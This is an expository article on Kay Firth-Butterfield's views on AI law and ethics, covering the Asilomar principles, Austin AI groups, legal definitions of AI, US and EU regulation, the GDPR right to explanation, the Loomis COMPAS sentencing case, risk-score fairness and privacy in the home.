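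She was more specific about weapons. Under the principle, countries should avoid an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets without a person deciding each time. Firth-Butterfield added that police might also use such weapons, a possibility she found "terrifying". Her addition is useful because a treaty between countries about war would not necessarily stop a government from using the same machines on its own citizens.

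According to another principle, advanced AI could profoundly change the history of life on Earth, and people should plan for it with matching care. Firth-Butterfield thought the profound change would come before AI was "advanced", and that people plan badly for the long term because their civil institutions don't encourage long-term planning. She was right about the timing, since AI systems were changing offices and classrooms well before people agreed on whether they counted as advanced.

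The most demanding principle, on value alignment, is that designers of highly autonomous AI should make sure its goals and behaviour fit human values for as long as it operates. Firth-Butterfield gave only "Yes!" as her answer.

Few people would reject the principle, but it contains two hard problems. People disagree about values, so somebody has to decide which ones the system should follow. Engineers then have to make sure it follows them, even in situations they never tested. Bray had played down this kind of worry on CXOTalk by saying that no programming language yet let a machine change its ultimate goal. But a machine can do harm without changing its goal if its makers specified the goal badly. Developers still cannot give the assurance the principle calls for. It would be unfair to expect a solution from Firth-Butterfield, a lawyer answering a short questionnaire, and her answer is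 evidence only that she supported the aim.

### From AI Austin to the Responsible AI Institute

The World Economic Forum recruited Firth-Butterfield in 2017 as its head of AI and machine learning, according to Kaleh, and she stayed until 2023. If AI Austin launched in about March, she left her post as its executive director within about nine months.

By August 2018 several of the same people had helped set up AI Global, another Austin group. Stewart and Saxena were founding members, as were the University of Texas and the insurer USAA. Shah also listed, without a name, the Forum's head of AI and machine learning, which was Firth-Butterfield's job.

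AI Global had an online marketplace of AI tools that startups could build on, under ethical guidelines from the group's members. The tools used a common format for describing what each one does. Matt Sanchez, the founder of CognitiveScale, argued that defining these skills in a standard way would allow standard tests of their fairness. This is sensible, because it is hard to compare two systems when each company describes its own differently. But the format came from CognitiveScale, whose chairman was Saxena. Although others were free to use it, the company stood to gain if a non-profit's members adopted it.

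AI Global later became the Responsible AI Institute, with Saxena as chairman of its board. In *What's in a Name?*, the institute explained that its tools already had "Responsible AI" in their names. By then it was working towards a certificate for AI systems, which it said would be the first independent, accredited one in the world. Unlike AI Austin's call for common values, certification gives outsiders something to check.

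AI Austin probably grew into the Responsible AI Institute, but no source says so outright. The evidence is the people and institutions they had in common. The institute's founding date doesn't settle the question, because sources disagree on it. One of the institute's press releases gives 2017 and lists the founders as the University of Texas, USAA, the insurer Anthem, CognitiveScale and the Saxena Foundation, while another gives 2016. Cause IQ, a database of American non-profits, gives 2019, which may be when the organisation registered in its present form. The 2016 date would make sense if the institute counts AI Austin as its start. The Forum's biography of Firth-Butterfield calls her a co-founder of the institute, which is fair if it began as AI Austin or AI Global.

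The Austin AI Alliance is a separate organisation from AI Austin, despite the similar name. It started in late 2023 and had more than 120 members by April 2025, according to Wolman (2025), in *In Good Company*. Like AI Austin, it brings together companies, public agencies and the University of Texas, and it aims to retrain workers. It also holds regular events and works with the city on AI policies. Wolman mentions neither AI Austin nor Firth-Butterfield.

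## Courts, explanations and privacy: the legal arguments of 2016 and 2017

Firth-Butterfield set out her legal views most fully in "Artificial Intelligence and the Law: More Questions than Answers?", a four-page article published in fall 2017 in The SciTech Lawyer, an American Bar Association magazine. She had recently joined the Forum, but the article mostly covers subjects she had taught and discussed in Austin, and parts of it repeat what she told CXOTalk in November 2016. She argued that lawyers need a definition of AI, that judges would make most AI law, that people should be able to learn why a machine decided against them, and that AI threatens privacy at home.

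### Defining AI

Firth-Butterfield wrote that if lawyers can't describe something, they can't legislate for it or easily find existing law that fits. AI is hard to describe because it is a range of techniques rather than a single technology. She had suggested to CXOTalk that "artificial intelligence" could serve as an umbrella term for all of them. That works in conversation, but a statute needs a more precise definition so that companies can tell whether it applies to them.

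Her examples show how a definition can go wrong. Senator Maria Cantwell was preparing a bill that covered systems that "think and act like humans" or are capable of unsupervised learning, which means finding patterns in unlabelled data. This definition would probably exclude a program that learns to spot tumours from scans labelled by doctors, but it would include a shop's program for sorting customers into groups. Nevada defined AI as using computers to make a machine "duplicate or mimic the behavior of human beings". That arguably includes a pocket calculator, though this matters little in a law about driverless cars.

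Texas has since had to define AI. The Texas Legislature's first bill defined it as machine learning and related technologies that use data to train statistical models. That would have left out Lucid's system, Cyc, because people wrote its rules by hand. Yet a trader whom Cyc wrongly flagged for insider dealing would be no better off than one flagged by machine learning. The final version, the *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, which probably includes Cyc. The European Union's AI Act has nearly the same wording.

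Legislators can therefore agree on a definition, but they often don't need one. For example, the rules on automated decisions in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, apply however the software works. Firth-Butterfield also thought it "certainly arguable" that no existing precedent could apply to AI, because it is unlike any earlier product. That is hard to accept, given the decades of court cases involving robots that Ryan Calo had described in Austin a year earlier.

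### Waiting for a case

Firth-Butterfield told CXOTalk that lawyers are "always catching up", because common law develops only when there is a dispute. In the article she predicted that judges would make most AI law, since Congress seemed unlikely to take up AI soon, apart from driverless cars. She wasn't recommending this, and thought regulation was necessary to protect the millions of people who would buy AI devices, despite the common complaint that it stifles innovation.

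Europe legislated first, as she had expected. The AI Act came into force in August 2024 and puts duties on companies before anyone is hurt. The strictest duties are for "high-risk" uses, which include assessing loan applications, according to Euronews (2025). These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that came into force in July, as Cooley notes. According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, they will now apply from December 2027 to standalone systems and from August 2028 to systems inside other products, partly so that companies can have the technical standards first. People may therefore wait years for protection even where a legislature acts early.

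Her forecast about Congress was half right. AI is on the agenda, and Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens of bills. But by September 2026 Congress had passed only narrow measures, such as a 2025 law against intimate deepfakes, and much of the argument was about whether states should be allowed to legislate. In 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year ban on state AI laws, according to ML Strategies (2026). President Trump then tried to restrain the states by executive order, and in January 2026 the Justice Department set up a task force to challenge their laws, as K&L Gates' *How AI Governance Is Being Built in Real Time* (2026) describes.

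A House proposal would temporarily override state laws, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). A Senate draft from September would override them too, but it would also give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). If Congress adopts that duty, judges will probably still have to work out much of what it requires.

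The Texas Act, in force since January 2026, gives judges a small role. Among other things, it bans AI built with the intent to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act, so people injured by the software cannot. A company that fixes the problem within 60 days of a warning avoids the suit. The Act also overrides local AI rules, so the city of Austin can't add its own protections.

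Texas sued OpenAI in October 2026 for allegedly marketing ChatGPT as safe although its safeguards were failing. The state relied on its general law against deceptive trade practices, according to Smalley's *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety* (2026). OpenAI replied that it works with experts to improve its safeguards. Texas has used the same law against a gaming platform and five television makers, as Law360's *Texas AG Wields Consumer Protection Law Against Tech Cos* (2026) reports. Florida's Attorney General had already sued OpenAI under a consumer statute and older common-law claims such as public nuisance. The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI* reports dozens of individual lawsuits against the company.

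Firth-Butterfield was right that much of the legal activity in the United States would take place in the courts. But a judge who applies a consumer statute is not making common law in the way she described. Many of these cases may also end without a ruling, and a settlement doesn't give later courts a precedent to follow. In 2024, for example, Meta agreed to pay Texas $1.4 billion over facial recognition, according to Crowell & Moring's *Texas Targets Big Tech With Wave of Suits and Investigations*.

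Courts can also sometimes act before harm occurs. Klibanoff (2026) reported in *Ken Paxton sues ChatGPT-maker OpenAI* that Texas wants a district court in Collin County to require OpenAI to get a court-appointed evaluator's approval for new models. If the judge agrees, the court will be doing the job of a national regulator.

Firth-Butterfield's article also offered a middle way, "adaptive regulation", which the Kenan Institute for Ethics at Duke University had been considering. Legislators would pass a rule for one emerging technology, to give developers and users some security when they invested, and would review it early to see whether it was working. These aims conflict, because a company can't rely much on a rule that may change in two years. A review also gives the industry another chance to lobby.

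Texas has tried something similar to adaptive regulation, but it starts by waiving rules instead of making one. Companies can test AI systems for up to 36 months without certain licences, and they report the results every quarter. A state department recommends changes in the law to the legislature each year. This should produce the evidence that an early review needs.

### The right to an explanation

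Firth-Butterfield's main example of transparency was a refused loan. If an algorithm turns down an EU citizen, she wrote, the GDPR lets that person require the lender to explain the decision. She had told CXOTalk that a machine should explain its decision because a human making the same decision could have. This somewhat overrates human explanations, which often don't give the real reasons. Still, an applicant who gets a bare refusal from a computer can't argue with it or ask for the manager, as they could with a loan officer.

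The GDPR is narrower than the article implied, although it protects anyone in the EU, not only citizens. Suppose a woman in Vienna applies online for a €5,000 loan and software refuses her within seconds. Article 22 allows a company to leave such a decision entirely to software only in certain cases, such as when a contract requires it or she has explicitly consented. In those two cases, she can ask for a human to review the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". These rules might not have applied if a loan officer had seriously considered her application and used the software only for advice.

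Scholars disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation. Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that it did. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied that the regulation mentions an explanation of a particular decision only in its preamble, which isn't binding. They thought the articles promised only a general account of how the system works. On that reading, the lender could tell the woman in Vienna that it considers income and past debts without telling her which of them led it to reject her application. Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles answered in 2017 that information is hardly "meaningful" unless it helps people use their other rights, including the right to contest the decision.

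The EU's Court of Justice largely settled the matter in February 2025. An Austrian mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. Her credit score was good, according to *Credit reference agencies, consumer profiling and the GDPR* (2025). The Court ruled that she was entitled to learn which of her personal data the company had used and how. According to the Court's summary, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), handing over the algorithm isn't enough, but it could be appropriate to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

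David Bray had warned on CXOTalk that explanations might expose companies' intellectual property. The Court ruled that a company claiming a trade secret must show the material to a regulator or judge, who decides how much the customer may see. Firth-Butterfield's account of the loan was therefore debatable when she wrote it and is roughly correct now, at least for decisions that a machine effectively makes.

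### The Loomis sentence

Her other example was the sentencing of Eric Loomis. Wisconsin prosecutors believed he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. Before sentencing, the judge received a report from COMPAS, a program that compares a defendant's record and interview answers with data on other offenders and rates the risk of reoffending from one to ten. It rated Loomis as high risk on all three of its scales. The judge refused probation, citing the scores, Loomis's record and the seriousness of the crime, and sentenced him to six years in prison and five under supervision.

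Loomis appealed on the ground that he couldn't check the score. The company behind COMPAS treated its method as a trade secret and wouldn't disclose how it weighed each factor. In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court replied that he could at least check the 21 questions and answers in the report and argue that the score was wrong. This was a weak answer, because Loomis could have objected if the report had listed twelve arrests when he had had eleven, but he couldn't have found out whether the extra arrest affected his score. His expert witness pointed out that the sentencing court didn't even know whether COMPAS had compared him with people in Wisconsin, New York or California.

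The judges did limit the program's use. A court may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or for how long, or as the deciding factor in whether an offender can safely stay in the community. Reports must also include warnings about the program's secrecy and about studies suggesting racial bias. But a judge can't tell from these warnings whether a particular score is too high.

Firth-Butterfield wrote that the Supreme Court rejected the appeal because Loomis would have received the same sentence anyway. It was the trial judge who said that. The Supreme Court upheld the sentence because other factors supported it and the scores hadn't been decisive.

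She also suggested that under the GDPR a defendant could ask how the computer had reached its decision. Loomis could not have done so, because the regulation doesn't govern a Wisconsin court sentencing a man in Wisconsin. It wouldn't help a defendant in Paris either, since it excludes the work of criminal justice authorities, which a separate EU directive covers. That directive's right of access doesn't extend to the logic behind automated decisions, and its restriction on decisions made by machine alone wouldn't apply to a sentence like Loomis's, which a human judge passed.

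The EU's AI Act comes closer to what she wanted. It gives people a right to an explanation of the role a high-risk system played in a decision, even when a person made the final choice, and its high-risk list includes tools for predicting reoffending.

### Bias in the scores

When Bray praised a Californian system for recommending bail without considering race, Firth-Butterfield answered that people of colour were still getting heavier sentences where courts used such models. She was probably thinking of an investigation by the news organisation ProPublica, which she later cited in the article. ProPublica compared the risk scores of about 10,000 defendants in Broward County, Florida, with what they did afterwards, and found that black defendants were far more likely than white ones to be wrongly rated as higher risk, but it didn't measure sentences.

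She said the disparity arose because the program had learned from biased historical data. That is plausible, and leaving race out of the data doesn't remove the bias, because arrest records depend partly on where the police patrol. But better data might not remove the disparity. The makers of COMPAS replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both races, and researchers soon proved that a score with this property generally can't also have equal error rates for two groups that reoffend at different rates.

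In a hypothetical case, the program rates two groups of 100 people. In both, 60% of those rated high risk reoffend, and 20% of the rest do, so a rating means the same thing for everyone. If 50 people in the first group reoffend and 30 in the second, the program must have rated 75 people as high risk in the first group and 25 in the second. It has then wrongly rated as high risk 30 of the 50 people in the first group who did not reoffend, or 60%, but only 10 of the 70 in the second, or 14%. An explanation of how the program works would reveal this problem, but someone would still have to decide which kind of fairness matters more.

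### Systems too complex to understand

Some scientists argued against Firth-Butterfield's side that transparency was an illusion, because people wouldn't understand a complex AI system even if they could see everything inside it. She reported this objection fairly, but she used "black box" for two different problems. COMPAS was opaque because a company kept its method secret, so disclosure would have helped. A large machine learning system is opaque even to its makers, and a defendant would learn nothing from seeing its millions of internal numbers.

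The Court of Justice's suggestion works for both. A lender can run the same application again with a higher income and see whether the decision changes, without understanding how the system works. The applicant learns that another €300 a month would have got her the loan, but not whether the lender had a good reason for setting the threshold there. The lender can also choose to tell her about income and leave out that a different postcode would have worked too.

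The sceptical scientists proposed regulation by algorithm instead. In a driverless car, standard algorithms would do the driving and keep learning from data, while a "guardian" algorithm kept them within set limits. If the car began to pick up its owner's habit of speeding, the guardian would stop it. This is a good idea where someone can write the limit down, as with a speed limit, but it is much harder to write one that stops a bank's software from refusing people unfairly. An injured cyclist also wouldn't learn from a guardian why a car that stayed within its limits hit her. Firth-Butterfield objected by asking who would guard the guardians. Her question also applies to the separate filters that AI companies now run over what chatbots receive and produce.

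She preferred a technical standard, P7001, which the IEEE initiative on AI ethics had recommended and a working group was then drafting. She was the initiative's vice-chair, so she was promoting her own organisation's work. The idea behind P7001 is that different people need different kinds of transparency. After a driverless car crashes, an investigator needs a detailed record of what the car sensed and did, a lawyer needs evidence for allocating blame, and the public needs enough information to decide whether to trust such cars.

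The IEEE completed the standard in 2021. It sets graded levels of transparency for each group, which engineers can build to and buyers can ask for. The standard is voluntary unless a law or contract requires it. Such records would also help lawyers cross-examine an algorithm by questioning an expert on the system, a job she had predicted for them on CXOTalk.

### Privacy at home

Firth-Butterfield wrote that AI systems need huge amounts of data, so everything people do is worth money to somebody. Her main worry was devices that listen to people at home. Some record all the time, while others, such as Amazon's Alexa, wait for a "wake" word.

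After a man died at the home of James Bates in November 2015, prosecutors charged Bates with murder and asked Amazon for any Alexa recordings. Amazon refused, citing privacy and free speech. Bates's lawyer later obtained recordings and released them, so no court decided whether Amazon had to hand them over. Prosecutors eventually dropped the charge. The case also shows how slowly judge-made law can develop, since a dispute may reach court and still leave the legal question open.

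Firth-Butterfield thought children were in a worse position. They have a right to privacy under a United Nations convention, but by the time they are old enough to use it, their parents may have filled the house with recording devices and given that privacy away. The United States has never ratified the convention, so American children need other laws. Later cases support her concern. In 2023 Amazon agreed to pay $25 million to settle federal claims that it had kept children's Alexa recordings for too long. According to AI Law Wiki's *News May 12 2026* (2026), Texas sued Netflix in May 2026 over its handling of users' data, alleging among other things that it collected children's data without their parents' consent.

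She also doubted that parents knew enough to protect their children. A British Wi-Fi company had included in its terms a promise by users to clean toilets for 1,000 hours, and only one of the thousands who logged on read it. She noted that Germany had banned an AI doll called Cayla instead of leaving the choice to parents.

This does not fit easily with what she had said earlier in 2017 about the Asilomar principle on privacy. Under that principle, people should have the right to see and control the data they generate, because AI systems are so good at analysing it. Firth-Butterfield told the Future of Life Institute that she would reword the principle to mention the power of AI before the right, which would make the reason for the right more prominent but barely change the meaning. She said she supported the principle because of the arguments of the IEEE initiative's privacy committee, the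 danger of personal data falling into the wrong hands, and the money the data is worth. She thought people should choose when and how to sell their data, and society should encourage them to share it for purposes such as public health.

A right to choose does little for people who click "agree" without reading. She came close to an answer in the article when she quoted German guidance on data from cars, which treats sharing as voluntary only if drivers have serious alternatives. By that test, agreeing to a doll's terms is hardly voluntary if the doll won't work otherwise.

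Both versions of the principle also miss a problem she herself pointed out, that computers can draw conclusions about people from their data. She cited a Cambridge study in which ten Facebook "likes" were enough for a computer to assess someone as well as a colleague could. People generate their likes but not the conclusions drawn from them, and control over the likes doesn't clearly give them control over the conclusions.

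The Texas Act has a similar gap. It amends the state's biometric privacy law so that a company can't treat a photograph on the internet as consent to capture someone's face geometry, unless that person posted it. But it exempts the use of faces and voiceprints to train AI, unless the system is used to identify a particular person.
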